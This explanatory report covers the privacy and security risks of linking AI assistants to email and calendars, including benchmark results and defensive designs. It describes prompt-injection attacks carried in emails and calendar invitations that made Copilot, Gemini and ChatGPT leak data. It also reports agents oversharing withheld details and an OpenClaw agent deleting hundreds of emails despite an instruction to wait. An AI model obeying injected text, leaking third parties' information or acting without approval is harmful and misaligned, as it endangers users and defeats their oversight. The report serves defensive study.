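Clockwise made a calendar assistant that moved meetings to leave people more time for focused work. It closed on 27 March 2026, when its team joined the software company Salesforce. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* later reported that Clockwise still had access to calendars and staff directories through dozens of enterprise accounts, including those of four security engineers and several executives.

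The closure is well documented. In *Our Next Chapter*, Clockwise gives the date and promises to delete all user data "shortly after" it, without transferring any to Salesforce. TechRadar's *Salesforce recruits team behind calendar app Clockwise into Agentforce* reports the same date and deletion plan. It is less certain that access grants survived the closure, because the evidence comes only from Material Security, which sells a product for finding them.

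Its account is plausible, though, because a company's closure does not by itself revoke the access its customers granted. Clockwise needed calendar access to keep its promise to remove the events it had created, such as blocks of focus time. In its closure notice, Clockwise does not tell customers to revoke that access afterwards, and it says they will get no confirmation that their data has been deleted. An earlier Clockwise policy gave the company 30 days after a request to remove data from its live systems, but excluded most data held in services run by other companies.

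A surviving grant doesn't prove that anyone used it. If Clockwise's servers stopped using their refresh tokens on the closing date, those tokens should have expired by late September under Google's six-month rule. Until then, a thief with the stored tokens and the program's own credentials might have been able to open customers' calendars. Clockwise could have prevented this by revoking every token on its last day.

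Unused access appears to be common. In the 20 Google Workspace environments that Material Security examined, 51.5% of grants had gone unused for at least 90 days, and 1,526 of those unused grants still gave full access to Gmail. The sample is small, but the result fits what Balash and colleagues found when they showed people their own lists.

### Disconnecting is not deleting

Disconnecting an account leaves earlier copies in place, so users need other controls to remove them. The table shows what each control does in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI.

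| What the user does | What it stops or removes | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pauses or deletes a Gmail task | That task's processing of new messages | The Gmail connection and earlier results |
| Disconnects Gmail | Access through that connection, including mailbox monitoring | Conversations and saved memories |
| Turns off suggested prompts | Prompts based on account data | The connection, scheduled tasks and existing data |
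| Deletes a conversation | The conversation, normally within 30 days | Saved memories, and data that OpenAI has separated from the user's identity or must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Deletes saved memories | The remembered details | The conversations they came from |

A user who wants to remove everything therefore has to disconnect the account, delete the relevant conversations and check the saved memories. It would be easier if the assistant offered all three steps when the user pressed "Disconnect".

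Training raises a similar problem. OpenAI does not train its general models directly on data from linked Google apps, except for text that the user pastes into a conversation, text that appears in ChatGPT's answers, and conversations that the user submits as feedback. Users can prevent this training by turning off the setting that lets OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It is best to do this before linking an inbox, because deleting a conversation later would not undo training that had already used it.

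European law also treats stopping the processing of data separately from deleting it. When a user withdraws consent, the company must stop the processing that relied on it, but earlier processing remains lawful. The user has a separate right to ask for stored data to be erased, with some exceptions.

### The people who never pressed Allow

The user can at least find these settings, but the people who write to the user usually don't know there is anything to switch off.

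This became a public dispute in August 2026, when OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search and summarise a user's Apple Messages on a Mac, and draft and send replies. Sataua (2026) explained in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the user has to install the plugin and approve several permissions, but the other people in the conversations don't approve anything. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* added that nobody will tell them about it. Linking an email inbox raises the same problem.

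One person's messages can involve a large number of other people. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that imitate a particular person, used a message archive that included 2,949 other people. These friends, colleagues and partners had not explicitly consented. The researchers removed their names from the system, which gave them some protection but could also prevent the system from recalling useful information.

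*IDP-Bench* (2026) uses the term interdependent privacy for cases where one person shares data that is also about others. Calendars contain a lot of this data. An event can show who is meeting whom, and a title such as "Mum's scan" reveals a relative's medical appointment. Families often share calendars, so if one partner lets the assistant edit all events in their account, it may also be able to read and change the other partner's appointments. Restricting the assistant to calendars the user owns would prevent this, but those calendars would still contain information about the family.

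### May a mailbox owner share what others wrote?

There is a good case for letting people use a helper with their mail. Executives have long had secretaries who open their letters, and people ask friends how to answer a difficult message. Someone with poor eyesight may need a person or a machine to read every letter aloud. An assistant that needed each sender's permission first couldn't search an inbox for a train ticket. Senders generally know that a recipient may show their message to someone else.

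The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on security, described the risk from the Messages plugin as "a human trust problem" more than a technical one, because a contact could always take screenshots and store them with any cloud company. It also accepted that AI amplifies the risk. The GDPR doesn't apply to private individuals' purely personal or household activity, but it does apply to companies that process the data for them.

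The main objection is that an assistant can search years of correspondence in a few seconds, whereas a friend who helps with one letter sees only that letter. Paul Walsh, a security expert whom Sataua interviewed, also distinguished between one person breaking another's trust with a screenshot and letting a third party into the whole conversation. He compared the plugin to spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought "spyware" was "a little too strong" because the user has to turn the feature on, but he still saw a significant risk.

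If an assistant stores a copy of a message, the copy remains until somebody deletes it. Walsh worried that copies on another company's servers would give hackers or the authorities a way around the encryption that protects messages between two phones. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them, doesn't index the whole history, and keeps desktop conversations on the user's computer by default. But if the user stores a conversation in the cloud, the messages in it are stored there too. The encryption argument is weaker for ordinary email, which the account provider can usually read already, but linking an assistant still adds another company that may keep a copy.

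The third problem is disclosure to others. In experiments in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers put sensitive details in an owner's routine email, and agents handed messages over to other people who asked for them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that even without such a request, an agent may carry information between parts of life that the user keeps separate. The law firm Holland & Hart is concerned about messages between lawyers and clients, and advises against texting about highly sensitive matters.

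*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) gives a similar example, in which Alice and Bob both let their email provider analyse their messages for targeted marketing. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a good deal about Carol, who has not consented. The EU's data-protection supervisor recommended a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of other people whose data is involved.

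Carol's example is about advertising, and the case for letting an assistant use her information to help Bob is much stronger. If Bob asks an assistant when Carol's party starts, it uses her information for roughly the purpose Alice sent it for. Bob's permission seems enough for that, but not for the assistant's maker to reuse Carol's details for its own purposes, or for the assistant to repeat them to Bob's employer.

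### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity explains why these cases differ. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it was shared.

On this view, whether a fact should be shared depends on the context, not just on whether it is "private" or "public". A user's hospital appointment can be appropriate to mention in a message to their partner and inappropriate in a status report to their manager. The assistant may need to read the appointment in both cases, if only to avoid double-booking, so the concern is whether it mentions the appointment to the manager.

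Assistants can get this wrong in several ways. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes an agent that sends the protected fact, or more detail than the task needs. An agent can also put information where too many people will see it, such as the description of a calendar event or a group email thread. Or it can leave out the fact but give enough context for the recipient to guess it. For example, a manager who knows an employee has been ill may work out why the employee is "at the clinic until noon". A filter that searches for forbidden words would probably miss this.

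### How often assistants tell the wrong person

Two recent studies tested whether agents respect these norms when no attacker is involved. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 117 everyday tasks in a simulated workspace with a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and other apps. Each task included some items the agent had to share and others it had to leave out. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have left out in 67.9% of tasks, and 12 of the 15 did so in more than half.

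An agent can also avoid leaks by refusing to work, so the researchers calculated a second rate:

Leakage when the agent attempts the task = L / (1 − R)

GPT-5.4 leaked information in 18.8% of all tasks, but it refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 refused very few tasks and leaked in 14.0% of its attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information more often than any other model, but leaked in 98.3% of its attempts.

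In another test, agents had to operate the apps themselves. The user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send Nora a quick message with what remained. After 13 steps of switching between the apps, the agent sent her all 12 items, including vet and dry-cleaner errands and the name of an outside business contact. Across the whole test, it leaked information in 6 of the 14 tasks for which it produced a message or other output.

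*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a larger set of apps, including Gmail and Google Calendar. Its 936 tasks use invented people and data. For each task, a language model took the viewpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone relaxed, and judged which details the agent should withhold. The researchers listed a detail as one to withhold only if all three judgments agreed, and they checked the list against privacy laws or regulations. They also checked that the agent could finish the task without disclosing any listed detail. In one example, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent includes a sensitive background check in its message to the hiring manager.

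The table gives results for six of the 12 combinations tested. The framework is the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
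| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

All six completed nearly every task, so ability alone doesn't explain the differences. The framework also mattered, since Claude Opus 5 leaked more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code. An agent that doesn't leak a secret the first time may leak it the next, so the last column matters for anyone who gives an assistant the same job every week.

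Agents protected information that looks sensitive better than information that is sensitive only in context. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit-card details but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Of the apps they read from, the calendar had the highest leakage rate. This is a particular concern for scheduling assistants, which have to read the calendar and write to other people.

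These rates do not predict how often an assistant will leak information in everyday use, because both teams deliberately looked for difficult tasks. *AgentCIScope* kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something, and worded its instructions to encourage oversharing without asking for it. Goel and Gurevych advise using their figures to compare agents. The results do show that the better agents could do the same work with far fewer leaks, so much of this oversharing is avoidable.

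When Goel and Gurevych instructed three models to name the recipient and the applicable norms before writing, leakage in attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The share of tasks in which the models included the required information rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. A separate model that removed sensitive details from finished drafts also reduced leaks, but it deleted so much necessary information that only 22.5% of the messages were still adequate.

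Third parties sometimes accept the sharing of limited information about them. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, asked 169 people to judge messages with different amounts of detail and identifying information, from the position of the sender, the recipient or the person discussed. One participant imagined a friend's agent telling a mutual friend about the participant's recent traumatic experience. The participant accepted the general versions and rejected the detailed ones. Overall, participants were less willing to accept names and other identifying details when an AI agent shared them than when a person did. An assistant explaining why a meeting has to move could therefore write that a colleague is unavailable and leave it to the colleague to say why.

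## Instructions hidden in emails and invitations

In the tests of oversharing, nobody was trying to trick the assistant, but anyone can try by sending the user an email or calendar invitation that contains instructions for the assistant. This attack is called prompt injection, and it succeeds if the assistant obeys the instructions as if they came from the user.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards those messages to the attacker. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so they don't have to choose a victim.

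### Why email and calendars are exposed

Anyone who knows an email address can put text into that inbox. They can often put text into the calendar too, because Google Calendar can add invitations before the user accepts them. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026), written by the maker of a connector for Proton's email service, calls the inbox "a dialogue-box that strangers can write into".

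A language model receives the assistant maker's instructions, the user's request, and any emails the search returned as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in an email as if it came from the user. The software can mark where an email begins and ends, but the model still has to interpret the marks. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs a customer's name as a command, but language models have no such separation.

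The best recent models can usually distinguish instructions from data, as their test results show, but they do so by judgement, and a cleverly worded email can mislead them. TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* overstates the problem when it says that AIs cannot make this distinction.

### The dangerous combination

To steal information through an assistant, an attacker needs the assistant to have access to private data, read text that the attacker can write, and have some way to send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

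An ordinary inbox assistant can read private information, such as the user's test results and password-reset links. It also reads mail from strangers and can send email, so instructions hidden in a stranger's message could make it send that information to an attacker. Even an assistant that can't send email may be able to leak the information in other ways. It could add an outside guest to an event and put the information in the description, fill in a web form, or show the user an image that the browser fetches from the attacker's server.

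Some attacks need less than this. If an assistant can read invitations from strangers and delete events, instructions hidden in an invitation could make it delete the user's events without sending anything to anyone. Background tasks make attacks easier, because an assistant that processes each email as it arrives will read the hostile one without being asked.

### Four demonstrations

Researchers have shown such attacks against the assistants of three large companies. *EchoLeak* (2025) analyses one on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant that could read an employee's emails and files. An attacker outside the company, with no access to Copilot, could send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, its answer included an image link that sent the information out without the employee clicking on anything. The attack got past Copilot's filter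 for injected instructions, another filter for outside links, and browser restrictions on where content could load from.

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Ben Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's assistant, Gemini, by planting instructions in calendar invitations. Gemini read the instructions when the user asked about upcoming meetings. Some of the attacks affected other apps, for example by starting a Zoom call. The attacks could launch apps only on Android phones, where the operating system gave Gemini permission to do so.

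In September 2025, security researcher Eito Miyamura used a calendar invitation to make ChatGPT search a linked Gmail account and leak what it found. *Compromised Google Calendar invites can hijack ChatGPT’s Gmail connector and leak emails* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reports that the attacker needed only the victim's email address, but the victim had to have linked the accounts and then asked ChatGPT for help. Because ChatGPT could consult those accounts automatically, a casual question about the day's meetings could make it read the malicious invitation.

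Miggo Security's finding about Gemini came out in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the instructions were in an event's description, one of the fields Gemini reads to answer questions about the user's schedule. TechRepublic's *Google Gemini Flaw Let Attackers Access Private Calendar Data* explains that the instructions had no effect until the user asked an ordinary question, such as whether they were free on a certain day.

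The table compares the four. Its entries on Google's fixes come from the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) and *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposes Private Calendar Data* (2026).

| Demonstration | What the assistant could use | What the attack exposed | Real victims | Fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | The employee's emails and files | Information from those emails and files | None, according to Microsoft | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers |
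| Calendar invitations, Gemini, August 2025 | Calendar, email, phone apps and smart-home devices | Emails, the user's location and control of the devices | None reported | Google added protections |
| Calendar invitation, ChatGPT, September 2025 | Gmail and Google Calendar | Private emails | None reported | No specific fix reported. Users can turn off automatic use of the accounts |
| Miggo's finding, Gemini, January 2026 | Google Calendar | Details of private meetings | None reported | Google patched it |

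Five months later, after Google had added protections against hostile invitations, Miggo found another way to use such invitations, so fixing one route evidently doesn't close the others.

Criminals are now trying the technique too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to fool both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. In November, Microsoft said its Defender software had caught almost 10,000 injection attempts in email within four weeks (Touil, 2026, *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*). That figure counts only attempts that Defender stopped, so it shows that attackers are interested but not how often they succeed.

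The danger extends to the consent screen. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (October 2026) found that in all 73 test runs without a defence, text on a web page led browser agents to authorise access not named in their task.

### Training models to resist

The most direct defence is to train the model on examples of injected instructions until it learns to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. This needs no extra work from the user. But the training shouldn't make the model ignore every instruction in the inbox, because users sometimes want it to follow one, as when they say "do what Anna asks in her message".

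Training has made a large difference. Gray Swan, a security company, built a benchmark together with model developers and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions because they worked against many models. The scenarios involve harm such as stealing private data, destroying data or making unwanted payments. Anthropic gives these results for September 2026:

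| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection filters, while the other companies' models may have had extra protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test.

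The tool-use part of the benchmark is the most relevant to an email assistant, since connectors work through tools. None of the attacks in this part worked on Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, compared with 4.1% when the model operated a computer through the screen. So an agent that opens webmail and clicks buttons may be easier to trick than the same model with a connector.

These figures depend heavily on the attacks in the test. In July, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September it was 4.8%, most likely because the results now included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and still fail against a new one.

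It therefore also used an automated attacker that improves with practice. In coding tasks, the strongest version succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without injection filters. This attacker had trained on the test's own scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which few criminals could manage against a stranger's assistant. Anthropic's separate filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests had also weakened the protection against injection by passing those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack was on the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself went wrong.

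Email requests should trigger that filter less often, since under 10% of the benchmark's tool-use runs went to an older model. But Anthropic ran its adaptive tests only on coding and on operating computers through the screen, so there is no comparable figure for an email connector. Other companies have published less. VentureBeat noted in mid-2026 that only Anthropic gave separate prompt injection results for each kind of task.

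### Why a small success rate can still matter

An attacker can send more than one email. If each hostile message has the same chance p of success, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 messages all fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. At 0.1%, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is about 10%. A tenfold improvement in the model therefore helps a lot, but the attacker can offset it by sending ten times as many messages.

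| Hostile messages | Success rate of 1% | Success rate of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, worked 4.7% of the time, and the attacker succeeded within 100 attempts 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have succeeded within 100 attempts about 99% of the time.

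The formula overestimates the risk here because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, 1% of assistants would follow the instructions in every hostile message and the other 99% would follow none. The average success rate would still be 1%, but sending 100 messages to one assistant would be no more likely to succeed than sending one. Repeated attempts can also trigger a filter or alert the user, which makes later ones less likely to work.

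An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. And if many people use the same model, a message that works on one assistant will probably work on others, so the successes may come all at once. But the average number of successes is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. At a success rate of 0.1%, we would expect about ten of 10,000 hostile messages to work, whether the successes were spread over a year or all came on the same morning.

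A single user probably still receives few hostile messages, because the 10,000 attempts Defender recorded were spread over all the mailboxes it protects. The benchmark attacks were also selected for their strength, so a typical criminal's email may be weaker.

### Filters and what they miss

Filters can stop an attack at several points. Microsoft Defender now quarantines emails with injected instructions as phishing, so they shouldn't reach the inbox. Anthropic inspects the results that tools return, such as the text of an email, before the model acts on them. In Auto mode, a second filter checks the action the model is about to take and blocks it if it seems dangerous.

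Microsoft also uses spotlighting, which marks untrusted text to help the model recognise it (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes it along with other companies' defences). The marking supports the model's judgement but doesn't replace it.

The effect of Anthropic's filters varied widely between tests. Against the strongest coding attacker, checking tool results reduced the attack success rate on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. When the model operated a computer through the screen, the rate was 0.07% with or without the check. In a web browser, attacks succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without filters and in none with Auto mode. Even if all those attempts were independent, the true rate with Auto mode could still be as high as about 0.3%.

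Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat both filters independently, since one checks what comes in and the other checks what goes out. This is a good reason to have two, but EchoLeak showed that one carefully written email can get past several defences.

Filters also block harmless content and actions. A filter may quarantine a newsletter about AI security because it quotes an injected instruction, and a filter on actions may block an email that the user wanted to send. If this happens often, people will look for a way to turn the filter off.

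### Separating the plan from the email

Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL in 2025. It has two models, and the one that decides what to do never sees the emails, so the design doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

Suppose the user says, "Send Thursday's agenda to everyone at the meeting." The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that finds Thursday's meeting, lists its guests, finds the agenda and sends it to them. The second model reads the emails and picks out the facts the program needs, such as which attachment is the agenda. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything, even if an email contains instructions to do so.

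Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before each action, it checks this record against a set of rules. For example, a rule might forbid sending a private document to an address that appeared only in a stranger's email. An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the email.

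The hostile email can still supply a false fact, such as the wrong meeting time, or pass off another document as the agenda. If the user only wants a summary, the email can make it misleading. The rules catch some of these cases, but somebody has to write them, and strict rules will interrupt the user more often.

CaMeL is also a poor fit for requests whose steps depend on what an email says. If the user asks the assistant to deal with whatever the landlord wants, the first model can't write the full program without knowing what that is. Letting it read the email would again expose it to hidden instructions. The two models and the extra software also make the assistant slower and more expensive to run.

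Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach called information-flow control. Software tracks where data came from and who may receive it, and blocks actions that break the rules. Conseca applies the same principle to permissions by writing its policy from the user's request without seeing untrusted material. All three systems replace some of the model's judgement with fixed rules, so a more persuasive email doesn't help the attacker where a rule applies.

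### Removing one part of the combination

The simplest defence is to make sure the assistant never has private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out at the same time. Removing any one of them makes the assistant less useful.

Narrower permissions can reduce how much private data an assistant can access, but an assistant that can see only the user's busy times can't answer questions about a particular appointment.

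Users can also block some untrusted text. Tom's Hardware recommends setting Google Calendar to show only invitations that come from known senders or that the user has accepted. This would have stopped a stranger from using the ChatGPT attack, with little inconvenience for most people. Email is harder to restrict, because a business needs to hear from new customers and a job applicant needs to hear from new employers. Known senders aren't always safe either, since a criminal may have taken over a friend's account.

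The remaining option is to remove the assistant's ability to send data out. An assistant that only answers the user's questions and writes drafts is still useful, and it can read a hostile email without being able to reply to the attacker. Gmail's scopes can't enforce this limit, so the connector has to leave out the sending tool, and then no instruction in an email can trigger it. Considus removes some tools from its connector altogether instead of guarding them, and refuses some recipients depending on where the address appeared.

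The assistant's maker also has to block the less obvious ways for data to leave. Copilot needed only read access for EchoLeak to work, because the browser sent the data out when it fetched the image. Even an assistant with no tool for sending email should therefore not load images from unknown websites, open links by itself or invite outside guests to events. If the user wants it to send email, an approval step can help prevent leaks, provided the user checks the recipient and the text before approving.

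## When the assistant should ask before acting

When a user links Gmail to an assistant, they agree to let it send emails they haven't seen. An approval step lets them decide on each message or calendar event individually. It also takes up their attention, so the assistant's maker has to decide which actions are worth asking about.

### Four arrangements

The most cautious arrangement is to ask every time, as Claude does by default before sending an email from Gmail. 9to5Google reports that on team plans, the owner decides whether members can turn these questions off. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode was due to become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps in late October. It replaces most of the questions with an automated check.

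An assistant can also ask only when an action exceeds a certain level of risk. The connector in FastMCP2 Google Workspace Platform's *Gmail Elicitation System Test Suite* keeps a list of trusted recipients and asks for confirmation before it sends email to anyone else. This way, the user doesn't have to confirm every message to their partner. But an email to a trusted colleague can still have the wrong bank statement attached. Yan suggests building such lists gradually. After the user has approved several messages to the same person, the system could offer to stop asking for confirmation for that person, while still asking about new recipients.

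Some assistants only prepare drafts, including those using Google's own Gmail connector, which became generally available on 24 November. Smith (2026) found in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* that the connector can't send a draft, or edit one it has created, unless the developer has partner access. The user approves the message by pressing Send in Gmail, where the real recipients and attachments are visible. Drafts work well for email that can wait. Calendars generally have no drafts, so an assistant has to describe the change and wait for an answer, or put a provisional event on a separate calendar.

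The last arrangement is for the assistant to act first and report afterwards. It suits labels and private reminders, where the user can easily reverse a mistake. Yan proposes a short countdown for such actions, during which the user can cancel. If the assistant sends an email by mistake, the report usually comes too late for the user to undo it.

One assistant can combine these arrangements, for example by filing newsletters without asking but asking before it cancels a meeting.

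### How Summer Yue's agent deleted her email

Many people try to create an approval step by telling the assistant to ask first. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her own computer. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to." The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her much larger main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for her approval.

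Yue messaged the agent several times from her phone, ordering it to stop. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots of these messages and quotes her post: "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The reports put the number of lost emails in the hundreds, though some headlines claimed she had lost her entire inbox.

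LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure occurred during "compaction". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary omits the instruction to wait, the model continues without it. This would explain why the agent behaved well on a small inbox and badly on a large one. But the evidence comes from Yue's own posts, so other causes are possible.

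Yue's instruction and her orders to stop were only text for the model to interpret. The software would have carried out a deletion whether or not the model had retained her rule. If the software had held every deletion until she pressed a button, a model that had lost the rule could only have sent her an unwanted request. A stop button should likewise cut off the agent's tools instead of sending the model another message.

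### How software enforces approval

In *Azure Human Approvals*, Bertram (2026) counts a mechanism as an approval gate only if the task stops before the tool call and continues once an identified person has decided. Bertram describes two mechanisms that resemble approval but don't provide it. In one, a chat shows a card with buttons, but no program is waiting for the answer. In the other, the program requesting the action fills in the field that records the approval.

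Both the assistant's own software and the connector can prompt the user for approval before the assistant acts. Google's developer guide for its Gmail and Calendar connectors is called *Handle user approvals with form elicitation*. Elicitation is a feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that lets a connector ask the user a question during a task. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) defines two kinds. In form mode, the connector sends a message with fields for the user to fill in. In URL mode, it sends the user to a web page, for sensitive information that shouldn't pass through the assistant.

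Suppose the model tries to move a meeting that has six guests. The connector pauses the request and sends the assistant's software a question to display. The user can accept, decline or close the question, and the answer goes back to the connector. The sample code in *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026) runs the action only if the user accepts, and otherwise cancels it. This check is part of the connector's code, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

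The connector still depends on the assistant's software to show the question to a person. A connector must not send such questions unless the software has declared that it supports them. If it hasn't, the connector should refuse risky actions because it has no way to ask. Some software can also answer on the user's behalf. *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026) explains that when a user turns off all approvals in this coding tool, the tool automatically answers every question with "accept", without asking the user.

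Sending the approval request to a second device prevents the assistant's software from answering it. In a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, the assistant's server contacts the account provider, which sends a request to the user's phone and issues a token only if the user accepts. Otsuka and colleagues object that this method can't keep up with the pace of autonomous agents. That is a serious problem for an agent sorting 500 emails, but a much smaller one for an agent that sends three a day.

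The software also needs a rule for when the user doesn't answer. *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) gives a sample program that allows five seconds for an answer, asks up to five times and then refuses the action, on the principle that "Silence is not consent." Five seconds is too short for someone who has to read an email, so an assistant might keep the request open for a few hours. It should then check again before acting, because someone else may have taken a free calendar slot in the meantime.

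### What the request should show

A request to approve an email should show each recipient's full address, because the user can't tell from a first name that the assistant has picked the wrong Tim. It should also show the complete text and any attachments. For a calendar change, the request should show the event's title, its old and new dates and times, whether the change affects one meeting or a whole series, and which guests will be notified. A spoken request can include much less of this information.

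The details shown in a request for approval should come from the action the software is about to carry out, not from the model's description of it. Suppose the user asks to move lunch with Tim, and the model selects the budget review by mistake. The model's description may still read "Move lunch with Tim to 7pm", and the user will approve it. If the software looks up the selected event and displays "Budget review, Thursday, six people", the user can see the mistake.

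Accurate details of a single action may not be enough for the user to decide whether to approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the filename looks harmless, so the request gives the user no reason to refuse.

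The researchers tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, documents, or purchasing. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
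| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last version quoted the user's original limit and showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. The user then had to judge whether this broke the limit. The facts came from a separate monitor that recorded the agent's actions, so the agent's own account couldn't mislead the user.

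Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The advantage of the combined statement over the log was 10 approvals out of 120, which could be due to chance. The combined statement didn't help with unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either version. People who saw the best version still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they had all the information they needed to refuse.

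Hossain and colleagues also recommend tying the approval to the exact action the user reviewed. If the agent changes the recipient or attachment afterwards, the software should ask again.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many similar requests tend to stop reading them. The highest reported approval rates come from coding tools, which may ask for approval dozens of times a day. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, then put the figure at 97% in August 2026. These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

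Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also arguing for fewer prompts.

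*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

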